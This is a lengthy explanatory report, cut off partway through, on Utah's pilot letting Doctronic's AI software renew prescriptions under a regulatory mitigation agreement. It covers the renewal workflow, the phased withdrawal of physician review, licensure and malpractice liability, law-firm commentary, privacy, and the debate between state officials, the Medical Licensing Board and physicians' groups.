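# Liability and medical licensure in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

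## How Utah came to let software renew prescriptions

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals is a state-supervised trial of software that decides whether a patient may keep taking a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The software belongs to Doctronic, a young health-technology company that runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with physicians for $39. On January 6, 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce described the pilot in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) as the first state-approved program in the country that lets an AI system legally participate in medical decisions about renewals.

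A renewal is a new authorization to keep taking a drug after the old prescription has run out. A refill is a further supply under a prescription still in force, which a pharmacist can normally dispense without new approval. State officials and Doctronic often write "refill" when they mean a renewal. The pilot covers only renewals of drugs on a fixed list, the formulary, which began with 191 common medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The formulary excludes controlled substances, such as opioids and stimulants, which the law restricts because people abuse them. Each renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days, and the software may not start a new drug or change a dose. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*.

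Renewing a prescription ordinarily requires a licensed clinician's decision. Doctronic could plan to have software make that decision because Utah agreed to temporarily waive certain rules. The state has had the power to make such agreements since 2024.

### The law of 2024

That power comes from the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149* (2024). The governor signed it on March 13 and it took effect on May 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Utah licensing provision in Bill on Artificial Intelligence Amendments*. Part of the bill is consumer law. It keeps businesses that use AI bound by consumer protection rules and requires people in regulated occupations to disclose when a customer is dealing with an AI. The rest set up the Office of AI Policy inside the Department of Commerce. The office opened in July 2024, Government Technology reported.

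The office runs a research program, the "learning laboratory", to study how AI products behave in practice and recommend changes in the law. Its main tool is the mitigation agreement, a contract in which Utah waives specific rules for one company, for a limited time and on conditions. People often call this arrangement a regulatory sandbox. The agency that regulates the company's field must also sign the agreement. For medicine, that is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses and disciplines Utah's health professionals.

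The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) now sets five conditions for applicants. An applicant must have the technical skill to run the product responsibly, enough money to meet its obligations, and a plan for monitoring the risks of relaxing the rules. The product must offer consumers substantial potential benefits that may outweigh those risks, and the test must be suitably small and short. The agreement must specify the limits on use, the safeguards, the rules waived, the disclosures to consumers and the reports the company owes. The office must audit the company regularly and may end the agreement at any time, for any reason. All laws stay in force unless the agreement expressly waives or modifies them.

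Zach Boyd, who directs the office, told Fierce Healthcare that the program is for products without a "good regulatory pathway" because current law is either ambiguous or forbids them (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). A company whose product is forbidden argues that legislators would not have meant to block a technology they had not foreseen. In an earlier Fierce Healthcare interview, Boyd acknowledged that the lines of who does what in medicine are "kind of sacred", but added that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time" (*Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*).

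Before it signed with Doctronic, the Utah Office of AI Policy signed its first agreement with ElizaChat, the developer of an app that schools can offer to teenagers for their mental wellness, as The Enterprise reported in *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs first regulatory mitigation agreement*. The office's guide, *Regulatory Relief Process*, describes a formal process: a first conversation, a short proposal of 2 to 10 pages, a meeting that includes the agencies concerned, and then an extended proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more. The Doctronic proposal that became part of its contract is ten pages long, not counting the drug list.

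Legislators revised the scheme while the pilot was running. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since May 6, 2026, raised the number of 12-month extensions the office may grant from one to two. It also redefined the mitigation agreements the office can offer, so that an agreement now "permits" a company to use AI despite a law that might hinder that use. Doctronic signed under the 2024 definition, which listed restitution to users, time to cure a violation before penalties, reduced civil fines and "other terms" suited to the technology.

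### One renewal, step by step

The workflow is in Schedule B of the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties signed although it still has "draft" in its heading. Schedule B is Doctronic's proposal, and the contract requires the company to follow it.

A Utah resident with high blood pressure who has used lisinopril, a drug on the formulary, for years and has no refills left can request a renewal through Doctronic's web application. She must first acknowledge a notice that tells her she is dealing with an AI, how the company will use her data and where she can complain to the state. She then creates a free account and proves her identity through an outside firm (the proposal mentions CLEAR and ID.me) to a federal standard for identity checks, partly to stop people from collecting several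 renewals under several accounts. Doctronic also says in its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* that patients confirm both identity and location at every request.

She then photographs the old prescription label or the pill bottle. Image-recognition software reads the drug, dose and name, and compares the name with her verified identity. If the names don't match or the software can't read the prescription, the request stops and she is directed to a technical support address rather than a physician.

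Once the label passes, the system checks for a prescription newer than the one in the photograph by querying Surescripts, a national network that carries electronic prescriptions and medication histories between prescribers and pharmacies. If her physician doubled the dose last month, the old label is out of date, and the system must escalate the case, which means handing it to a physician with a Utah license.

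The software then asks medical questions under eight headings. It confirms the drug, dose, frequency and route, and asks what condition the drug is for and whether it is working. It screens for side effects and checks the patient's other medicines and supplements for interactions. It asks briefly about recent changes in her health, including whether she has had the laboratory tests that people on the drug should have. Finally, it asks about allergies and about symptoms related to the drug or the disease. In the workflow as the parties first wrote it, nearly all of this depends on the patient's own answers. The only other evidence is the photograph and the Surescripts record.

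The software then applies clinical guidelines to the information it has gathered. If the guidelines support renewal, the prescription goes to the pharmacy the patient has chosen, subject to a physician's review in the early part of the pilot. The system must escalate her case if it falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information or raises a safety concern. She can also ask for a human physician at any point.

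The renewal reaches the pharmacy labeled as AI-generated. It lists a licensed Doctronic physician as the named prescriber, even when the software made the decision. The pharmacist can refer any doubts to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals of the same drug, the patient must see a clinician in person or by telehealth before getting another.

### The three phases

Doctronic and the state planned to withdraw physician review in stages, and Schedule B ties the stages to the number of patients.

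| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system |

The move from Phase One to Phase Two is the biggest change for the patient. A physician can stop a bad renewal in Phase One, but in Phase Two may not find the mistake until the patient has started taking the pills.

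The contract the parties signed based the move to Phase Two on 250 patients, with no division by class of medication. MedBound Times reported in January 2026 that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class, and law firms repeated this. That version is now roughly right. The Utah Office of AI Policy explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the parties changed the test, so each group of medications now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions within that group and the office has approved the move. The office gives no date for the change, but reporters had the per-class version in the month of the announcement, so the parties may have intended it from early on. The change did not require a new agreement because the contract let the office's director amend Schedule B in writing after consulting the Division.

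The new test is more cautious than the old one. The formulary sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, from cardiovascular drugs to eye drops. If the medication groups follow those classes, physicians would have to review more than 2,000 renewals before the whole list left Phase One. A class with few renewal requests could remain in that phase long after the blood pressure drugs had left it.

Sources also disagree about how much review Phase Two requires. An August 2026 Fierce Healthcare article, based on interviews with Doctronic's founders, described Phase Two as a check on a 10% sample of cases. Under the signed contract, physicians review every Phase Two renewal afterwards, and sampling begins only in Phase Three. The office's FAQ lists changes to the contract but does not mention a lighter Phase Two. Unless the office has left an amendment off that list, Phase Two still requires full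 retrospective review. The 10% figure may have come from Phase Three, where it is the top of the sampling range.

Under Schedule B, the parties will also judge each phase by how often the software approves a request, how often physicians agree with it, how often a prescription reaches the pharmacy without a technical fault and, from Phase Two, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human. The schedule sets no passing score for any of these measures. The office writes in its FAQ that a clinical tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric rate of agreement with clinicians before it moves to lighter review. Doctronic's contract, as signed, leaves that number to the office's judgment.

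### From signature to December 2026

Boyd and Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, signed the agreement on October 23, 2025. The last signature is dated October 24, and the 12-month term runs from then. The public learned of the agreement ten weeks later, in January, when the service was already running. The Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions*, published with the announcement, reported that the service had started in December.

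About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the pilot was still in Phase One and that the office needed more time before drawing firm conclusions. On April 20, 2026, the Medical Licensing Board, the panel of clinicians that advises the Division, called for an immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The state responded the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the pilot continued.

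The pilot continued with changes. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, the State of Utah listed outside validation of the data that Doctronic reports, stronger requirements on health records and continuity of care, and new terms and conditions to clarify liability. The slides also list the removal of one drug from the formulary, while the office's later FAQ lists two: butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache medicines, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

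In August 2026 the pilot was still in Phase One. "Right now it's still humans in the loop, doctors in the loop," Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare. The January announcement had described the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills, but ten months after the signing, a physician still reviewed every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. Much of the legal argument about the pilot therefore concerns Phase Two, which had not yet begun.

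It is less clear whether the agreement continued past its first year. Section 13 allowed Doctronic to request one extension of up to 12 months, at least 30 days before the term ended, which put the deadline in late September 2026. The amended statute allows two extensions, but the contract would presumably need an amendment before Doctronic could use the second. On November 25, 2026, a month after the original term ended, the office's FAQ still listed the term as October 2025 to October 2026. It described any continuation as a decision for the office and reported neither an extension nor a start of Phase Two. It also listed Doctronic among the companies currently renewing prescriptions under the program, which suggests that the agreement continued, though the page may have been out of date. If the office granted no extension, the waiver lapsed around October 24 and the ordinary rules apply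 to Doctronic again.

The wider program has grown. A second company, Legion Health, has an agreement to renew only psychiatric maintenance drugs, which the Utah Office of AI Policy contrasts with Doctronic's broad primary-care list. A third, August AI, also renews prescriptions. On October 6, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that Utah had approved three more pilots, which could eventually deliver care plans and medications without human review.

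### Licenses, discipline and lawsuits

The dispute over the pilot turns on a few legal ideas that are easy to run together.

A Utah medical license permits a physician to diagnose and prescribe, which would be illegal without a license. Under Utah's professional code, practicing without a required license is "unlawful conduct", while a licensed person who practices badly or dishonestly may commit "unprofessional conduct". The Doctronic agreement relaxes the rules on unlawful conduct mainly for the software, and those on unprofessional conduct for the named prescriber. It also relaxes some telehealth rules.

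The state enforces those rules through professional discipline. The Division investigates and can seek a reprimand, a fine, or the suspension or loss of a license. The case is between the state and the professional. A patient may start it with a complaint and may give evidence, but she receives no compensation from it. To seek compensation, she has to bring a civil suit, in which a court can order the defendant to pay her but cannot take away anyone's license. The two proceedings can run at the same time, and either can succeed even if the other fails or never begins.

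The usual civil claim against a clinician is malpractice, which is negligence by a health care provider that injures a patient. The patient has to prove four things, which a lisinopril renewal can illustrate. The drug can raise potassium in the blood, so physicians order periodic blood tests to watch for that. Suppose a renewal goes through for a woman whose kidneys have begun to fail and who has had no blood test in two years. Her potassium climbs, and she is hospitalized with an abnormal heart rhythm.

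To win a malpractice claim, the patient must prove four things. The first is duty, meaning that the defendant owed her professional care, as a physician does to a patient under treatment. The second is breach, meaning that the defendant did not do what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in the same circumstances. That standard of care might require a blood test before renewal. The third is causation. If the test would have come back normal, or if she would have taken leftover pills anyway, the missing test did not cause her injury. The fourth is damages, an actual harm for which a court can award money. A careless renewal that hurts nobody may concern the Division, but it gives the patient no malpractice claim. Duty is seldom in doubt with an ordinary renewal, because a particular clinician looked at the request and signed it. When software makes the decision and the named prescriber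 never sees the case, it is unclear who owed the duty.

Finally, a promise not to enforce a rule differs from immunity from suit. Such a promise binds whoever made it. The Division has promised not to enforce against Doctronic for renewals that comply with the agreement, and it has made a narrower promise to clinicians who only lend their names to those renewals. Immunity would bar claims by other people, including injured patients, and Doctronic did not receive it. Section 4 of the agreement leaves intact the legal remedies of anyone the technology harms, and section 6 preserves the right of users and third parties to seek them from the company. The office states in its FAQ that its agreements "do not grant a liability shield". The state, however, is protected by statute from responsibility for losses that arise from a company's part in the program, and Doctronic agreed in the contract to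 hold the office and the Division harmless.

A promise not to enforce a rule also leaves the rule in force, so conduct the Division has agreed not to punish may still be unlawful. The agreement's first grant of relief is worded as permission, under which Doctronic "may" authorize renewals using its technology, but most of the later grants commit the Division not to enforce rules.

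## What law firms told their clients in February 2026

Law firms began writing about the pilot within days of the January announcement, mostly in client alerts, which are short, free articles that explain legal developments to current and prospective clients. Two of the alerts date from February 2026. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, by partner Carolyn Metnick and colleagues, came out on February 13, according to HealthExec's *3 legal concerns for providers using AI to refill prescriptions*. Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles, carried Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (2026), by Daniel S. Zinsmaster, on February 25. Zinsmaster probably wrote it earlier, because he refers to February 23 as an upcoming deadline.

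*Utah's AI Prescription Renewal Pilot Could Inform Policy* (Ghosh and Godfrey, 2026), published by the legal news service Law360 on February 5, described an AI system that renews certain prescriptions "without direct physician involvement".

Client alerts have no legal authority. Sheppard Mullin labels its alert as attorney advertising and warns readers not to act on it without advice about their own situation, and Dinsmore calls its text a general guide. The firms wrote quickly from public documents. Sheppard Mullin's footnotes cite the state's press release and a federal executive order but not the most important document, the signed agreement. The agreement was already public, and the law firm Polsinelli had gone through it schedule by schedule on January 30 in *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* (National Law Review, 2026).

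Some of the alerts' factual mistakes would matter to a client. Sheppard Mullin lists pain medicines among the drugs the pilot excludes, but the formulary in the Utah Office of AI Policy's signed agreement has an "Inflammation/Pain" class that includes ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib. A physician who relied on the alert would wrongly assume that Doctronic could not renew a patient's naproxen. Dinsmore omits Phase Two and its full retrospective review, going straight from physician review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class to a random sample of about 10%.

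The firms also wrote for different readers, which explains much of why their concerns differed. Sheppard Mullin wrote for health care providers, and Polsinelli for companies that build AI tools. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, from January, is for pharmacies and providers that operate in several states. None wrote for patients, who would be the ones suing if a renewal did harm.

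### Licensing and liability

Dinsmore's chief concern is that the software is practicing medicine, because it makes clinical judgments and prescribes drugs, which the law reserves for licensed professionals. The firm then lists the rules that Utah relaxed for the pilot, which cover licensure, scope of practice (what each kind of professional may do), professional conduct and telehealth prescribing. It does not say outright whether this relief resolves the concern. But its next paragraph begins "Despite the permissions granted by the state of Utah" and turns to federal law, which suggests that Dinsmore considered the state-law problem solved while the pilot lasts. That view may be too optimistic, because most of the relief is a promise not to enforce rules that are still in effect.

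Dinsmore also asks about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The FDA had declined to comment on the pilot, saying it fell outside the agency's purview. The firm reports an objection from the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' organization, that the software lacks the full clinical context and the accountability to decide renewals independently. It also tells clients that the federal health department was asking for ideas on how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care. Dinsmore does not mention malpractice.

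Sheppard Mullin covers malpractice in a single sentence near the end. The firm says that liability and malpractice frameworks for AI in care decisions are "not yet fully settled" and advises providers to evaluate their exposure "in the context of shared accountability between AI systems and human clinicians". The advice is reasonable, but an AI system is not a legal person, so a court cannot order it to pay anyone. An injured patient would have to sue a company or a human being, and Sheppard Mullin does not suggest which.

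The same sentence also mistakenly refers to the pilot's "contractual malpractice coverage for AI decisions," which Sheppard Mullin thinks may influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility. The signed agreement has no term on malpractice insurance. Doctronic obtained its policy itself, according to company officials cited by Medical Economics (2026). The trade publication HealthExec repeated the phrase when it condensed the alert into three legal concerns for providers.

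Sheppard Mullin, Dinsmore and Polsinelli do not discuss the clause that matters most to a clinician thinking of working for Doctronic. In section 15(D) of the Utah Office of AI Policy's agreement, the Division promises not to enforce certain professional rules against a clinician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. The promise does not cover a clinician who interacts directly with a patient or another health care provider. A named prescriber who takes a pharmacist's call about a doubtful renewal may therefore lose this protection.

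A patient harmed by a renewal in February could have identified a defendant more easily than the alerts imply. The pilot was still in Phase One, so the patient could have brought an ordinary malpractice claim against the practitioner who authorized the renewal. The lawyers were describing the later phases when Ghosh and Godfrey wrote of renewals without direct physician involvement and Dinsmore later wrote of software that prescribes "without human intervention".

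None of the alerts says whom a patient should sue in those phases, and the courts had given the firms little guidance. In June, Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts had not worked out whether the company behind the software would bear the responsibility that normally falls on the doctor who signs the prescription, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet" (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

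Polsinelli, in the National Law Review, comes closest to explaining how a court might reason. It describes mitigation agreements as "not quite a safe harbor from all liability" and expects fights in state courts over "industry standards" that become legal duties for AI. If courts do treat such standards as duties, a patient's lawyer could cite Doctronic's own safety protocol in Schedule B as evidence of what a careful company does. Polsinelli overstates what Utah gave up when it writes that the Division will forgo enforcement for "any unlawful conduct" as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. The Division's promise covers only the use of the software to authorize renewals as Schedule B describes, and the Division can still act on other unlawful or unprofessional conduct.

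Polsinelli openly states that it took its account of problems with refills, such as inappropriate or excessive ones, from ChatGPT's answers to "a basic prompt", so the account is not evidence of how often refills go wrong. The firm's advice is more useful: it suggests that a company considering such an agreement ask what the tool is, what it is for, what data it takes in, what actions it produces and how accurate it is. It adds harder questions under those headings, including how much error the company can tolerate and whether the law allows the software to decide alone.

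### Patient data

Sheppard Mullin writes much more about privacy than about malpractice. The firm notes that even a routine renewal requires the software to handle protected health information, because it has to check the patient's identity, review her medical history and judge whether the drug is still appropriate. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal law on health privacy, requires providers, insurers and the contractors who handle data for them to safeguard that information. Its "minimum necessary" standard generally limits them to the information a task requires. Sheppard Mullin wants clear consent from patients, strong security and monthly reports to the state from which patients cannot be identified.

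The agreement already dealt with most of this. It waives no privacy law, and in Schedule B Doctronic agrees to encrypt health information and to process only the minimum needed for a safe decision. Section 6 adds two requirements that Sheppard Mullin does not mention. Doctronic must follow the state's data policies as if it were a government body, and it may not sell user data or use it for advertising or other commercial purposes, even if anonymized.

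The monthly reports pose a greater privacy risk. They include counts of approvals and denials and a random sample of excerpts from real cases. Doctronic must remove identifying details from the excerpts, but in a small town an unusual combination of drugs could still identify a patient. The office is also subject to Utah's public records law, so outsiders may be able to obtain some of what it holds.

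Sheppard Mullin also repeats Doctronic's public statement that it will not train future AI models on patient data, and recommends documentation and oversight to confirm it. Doctronic's program page, updated in July 2026, still tells patients that the company never uses their information to train AI models. But Schedule B, which Doctronic wrote, lists among its methods of improvement "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols". The two statements are compatible if "clinical outcomes" means overall figures, such as how often physicians overruled the software on a particular drug, but they conflict if it means what happened to individual patients. The agreement does not define the term, so anyone checking Doctronic's promise would need to ask the company what data the feedback loops use.

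Dinsmore reports the AMA's complaint that the software does not see enough of the patient's clinical context. Giving it more records would help to meet that complaint, but would reduce the patient's privacy by giving Doctronic more of her medical history. The minimum necessary standard does not forbid this, since a safe decision may need a longer history. But under that standard, Doctronic should be able to explain why renewing, say, an allergy drug requires a given record.

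### Three readings of one executive order

Sheppard Mullin's alert covers the federal government's plans for state AI laws at the same length as privacy. The President issued Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, to make the national approach to AI more uniform and less burdensome. The order directs federal agencies, including the Department of Justice, to evaluate state measures that could interfere with that goal. According to Sheppard Mullin, the federal government might then sue, argue that federal law overrides state law, or use federal funding as leverage.

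Sheppard Mullin, Quarles and Polsinelli reach different conclusions about whether Utah's approach fits the order. Quarles says it "appears to conflict" with the order, because a state acting on its own to authorize AI decisions adds to the differences between states that the White House wants to remove. Polsinelli, in the National Law Review, expects that structured pilots like those in Utah and Texas may satisfy the federal call for "minimally burdensome" oversight, and it finds the Doctronic agreement "minimal on its face". Sheppard Mullin thinks the pilot's limited scope and phased oversight could suit a government that favors innovation, but that Utah's own reporting rules and conditions could draw scrutiny if later federal standards differ.

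Polsinelli's reading fits the order's purpose better. The agreement lifts restrictions on an AI company. If the federal government had it struck down, Utah's ordinary licensing laws would apply again, and Doctronic would need a clinician to decide every renewal. Quarles is right that the pilot makes state rules less alike, but a White House that wants fewer obstacles to AI would gain little by challenging it. The most practical point for a provider deciding what to do now is Sheppard Mullin's, that the order does not repeal the states' authority over medical practice and prescribing.

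Quarles also discusses the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill by Representative David Schweikert that would let AI systems prescribe FDA-approved drugs. The firm suggests that the bill could displace state programs such as Utah's, but notes that an AI system could prescribe a drug only if state law authorized it to. That condition undercuts the suggestion, because a company would still need a state's permission, and few states other than Utah have tried to give it.

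### Renewals outside Utah

Quarles is the only one of these firms to ask what a pharmacist should do with an AI renewal. Most state pharmacy and medical laws are based on the assumption that a licensed human issued the prescription, and some states have begun to make this explicit. Oregon, for example, has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title since January 1, 2026. Quarles therefore asks whether a renewal that is lawful in Utah would be valid, invalid or ambiguous in a state that has not addressed AI prescribing, and whether a pharmacy may transfer it to a pharmacy in another state. It also asks how "corresponding responsibility", the pharmacist's own duty to judge whether a prescription is legitimate, works when software made the decision.

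The agreement settles part of this. Quarles asked whether pharmacies will be able to tell that software was involved, and they will, because every renewal carries an AI label. Doctronic may send renewals only to pharmacists licensed in Utah, and it tells patients that both they and the pharmacy must be in the state. That rules out the simplest cross-border case, in which the software sends a renewal straight to a pharmacy in Idaho. But a patient might collect a first supply in Salt Lake City, move to Boise and ask a pharmacy there to take over the prescription. The agreement has no term on transfers, and the Idaho pharmacist would have to look to Idaho law.

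Quarles describes the pilot as a state executive agency's policy and says some states may prohibit AI prescribing unless their legislatures authorize it. But the agency acted under the 2024 statute, so a state that required legislation could still copy Utah.

### The dispute within Utah's government

Another firm, Hooper Lundy & Bookman, wrote about the pilot before and after the February alerts. Its January 14 note, *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), was favorable and did not discuss liability. The firm thought the project could encourage other states to use regulatory sandboxes for high-stakes AI, and pointed to existing ones in Texas, Arizona and Delaware. It also mentioned Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let AI developers get temporary waivers of federal rules for up to ten years.

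On April 30, the firm wrote about the pilot again in *HLB's Digital Health Blog* (2026), this time covering a dispute within the state government. The Medical Licensing Board had called for a suspension, arguing that it was best placed to judge whether a decision to renew meets the standard of care. The Office of AI Policy had refused, finding that Doctronic's platform was "operating safely at the standard of care". Hooper Lundy & Bookman expect similar disputes in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which also haven't settled who oversees AI tools that make clinical decisions.

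In February, neither Sheppard Mullin nor Dinsmore had asked which part of a state's government should judge the software's medical decisions. That question may matter less to a provider worried about lawsuits than the dispute over it suggests. The office was assessing the platform as a whole, but a court hearing a malpractice claim would have to decide whether a particular patient's renewal met the standard of care, and a good overall record would not settle that.

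## The case for the pilot and the case against it

### Lapsed prescriptions and scarce physicians

The case for the pilot starts with patients who run out of medicine. A patient whose blood pressure prescription has expired may stop taking the pills if their physician has no free appointment for three weeks. In its January news release, the Utah Department of Commerce called failure to take medicines as prescribed one of the largest drivers of preventable health problems and avoidable spending. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, added that the problem costs over $100 billion a year in avoidable medical expenses. The department said renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity.

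Two months later, Doctronic's founders made the argument at greater length in *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* (Pavelle and Oskowitz, 2026). They write that the average American waits more than three weeks to see a primary care doctor and that the country will be short 120,000 physicians by 2030. Training a doctor takes over a decade, while computing keeps getting cheaper, so they want software to take over routine work, such as renewing a statin, a common cholesterol drug, for a stable patient. They cite Bob Wachter, the chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who has said he would let AI renew his own statin. They also want critics to compare the software with current care, in which they say 125,000 people die each year from not taking their medicines as prescribed.

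That number covers much more than expired prescriptions. People also stop taking drugs because of the price or the side effects, or because they feel well, and quicker renewals do little about those causes. The founders don't estimate how many of the deaths follow from a late renewal, although their argument depends on it, and the pilot hasn't produced an estimate either. About three months in, the Utah Office of AI Policy acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. It did have anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and convenience for pharmacists.

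State officials put more weight on cost and distance. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Margaret Busse, who heads the Department of Commerce, as hoping the pilot will show where AI can handle low-risk medical interactions, lower costs and widen access. Officials expect the largest savings of time and money in rural areas, where physicians are scarce, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

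Supporters differ on how far automation should go. In the state's news release, Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the 2024 law, described the principle as "doctor, not device", with automation supporting human judgment. Pavelle and Oskowitz reject the idea that medicine will always need a human in the loop. They accept that physicians matter for complex diagnoses and changing conditions, but argue that requiring a physician for every routine renewal treats the shortage as permanent. They told Nolan that they hope to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics, which is consistent with critics' view that renewals are a first step for the company.

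### A trial the state can stop

The Utah Office of AI Policy argues in its FAQ that most of the state's rules are older than the technology, so a rule can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm it was meant to prevent. The office signs mitigation agreements mainly to gather evidence on whether a rule needs updating, and how.

The strongest argument for the pilot is that Phase One can give legislators evidence about the software while a physician is still there to stop each mistake. It is the strongest because it doesn't depend on Doctronic's software being any good. If physicians check several thousand renewals and almost never disagree with the software, and the few disagreements are trivial, legislators would have a reason to relax the law for those drugs. If the software kept missing overdue blood tests, they would have a reason to leave the law alone.

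The office also points to its power to end the trial at any time. Under the signed agreement with the Utah Office of AI Policy, Doctronic must report every user complaint it receives and any adverse health outcome from a renewal that it becomes aware of. Within 30 days of the agreement's end, it must also give the office a written account of any harm to users and any lawsuits. The requirement to report adverse outcomes is weak because it covers only those Doctronic learns about. A patient hospitalized with a bleeding ulcer has no particular reason to tell the website that renewed her blood thinner. She could complain directly to the office, but she would first have to connect the bleeding to the renewal.

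Finally, officials argue that patients give up nothing by taking part, because they can still sue for malpractice. Doctronic told Nolan that its malpractice policy covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor.

### Michelle Mello's qualified support

Mello, the Stanford law professor, took a middle position in a JAMA Health Forum commentary published on March 19, 2026. She argued that provider shortages and the cost of visits are real obstacles to renewal, and that the pilot "deserves thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", as quoted in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. She considered several of its safeguards meaningful: the staged physician review, the escalation of complex cases, the limits on using patient data and the notice to patients.

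According to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Mello found little pre-launch evidence of how well the system performs. She also found no plans for an independent evaluation after the launch or for publishing Doctronic's own evaluation, and noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability.

Her other worry was that patients would lose contact with physicians, who use expiring prescriptions to get them in for a visit. A woman who comes in about her lisinopril may leave with a vaccination or an appointment for an overdue cancer screening. If software renews the drug, she loses that chance even when the renewal is correct. Comparing the software's decisions with a physician's would not reveal this loss. The agreement limits it by requiring a visit after a certain number of renewals.

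Utah has since acted on some of these points. The state reported in its slides for the Medical Licensing Board that an independent evaluation had begun, and it listed Mello as a member of the office's healthcare advisory group. The office has also published summaries of Doctronic's reports. Mello ended her commentary by comparing the pilot to the camel's nose in the tent and asking that someone be in control of what follows.

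### The Medical Licensing Board's letter

Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the Board, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of the program from news reports of the January launch, when the agreement was already more than two months old. "We were essentially told: 'Yes this is going on'", he recalled in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, adding that they were told they had no say in it.

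At the Board's meeting in March, several members told Zach Boyd, the director of the Office of AI Policy, that the pilot amounted to practicing medicine without a license and objected that Doctronic was renewing prescriptions without seeing the patient, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Others questioned particular drugs on the formulary or asked who would be liable. Smith said he was afraid nothing would happen "until we have some deaths". Boyd told them that individual physicians could not opt out, because the service is for consumers and the choice is the patient's. A family doctor who wants to examine a patient before renewing her drug therefore can't stop Doctronic from renewing it first. A telehealth company staffed entirely by humans could do the same, so the objection is partly to direct-to-consumer medicine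 in general.

In its letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made a medical argument and a procedural one. The medical argument is that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about whether to adjust the dose, whether side effects or new drug interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment "for months or years". Smith later gave the Associated Press the example of blood thinners, which are on the formulary and become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said he often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed.

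The Board also objected that the state told it about the pilot only once the program was running. It argued that people with medical backgrounds should review every such proposal beforehand, and that "AI or other financial motivations" had been allowed to override this duty. The Board strongly recommended suspending the program immediately, pending further discussion, but it also endorsed the Legislature's wish to explore AI and offered to help.

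Three of the 11 signatories are physician assistants, though press reports described them all as physicians. Judging by the Board's membership in its May minutes, the three members who did not sign were one physician and both representatives of the public. This split fits the Board's view that medical training reveals risks others miss. It also fits the view of Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose model bills would license AI medical services. He told the Associated Press that the resistance comes mainly from health workers' economic fears.

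In its medical argument, the Board describes what a careful renewal should involve. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addressed the separate question of whether physicians do all of this each time they approve a refill request, in considering whether to require access to patients' records.

### Physicians' groups, Public Citizen and the academics

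The American Medical Association objected within days of the launch. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Nolan that patients are at risk whenever someone makes a clinical decision without appropriate physician oversight, because medicine depends on judgment, context and accountability as well as the right answer. He welcomed AI for administrative work and decision support, as long as physicians remain responsible for the decisions. He also argued that a small error rate can do real harm at scale.

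Doctronic's own figures illustrate his point. The company told Nolan that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time and could serve tens of thousands of Utah patients in the first year. If that rate held for 20,000 renewal requests, the software and a clinician would disagree on about 160. Many of those disagreements would be harmless, and in some the software might be right. But physicians review only 5–10% of renewals in Phase Three, and a random sample of that size would include only about 8 to 16 of the disagreements.

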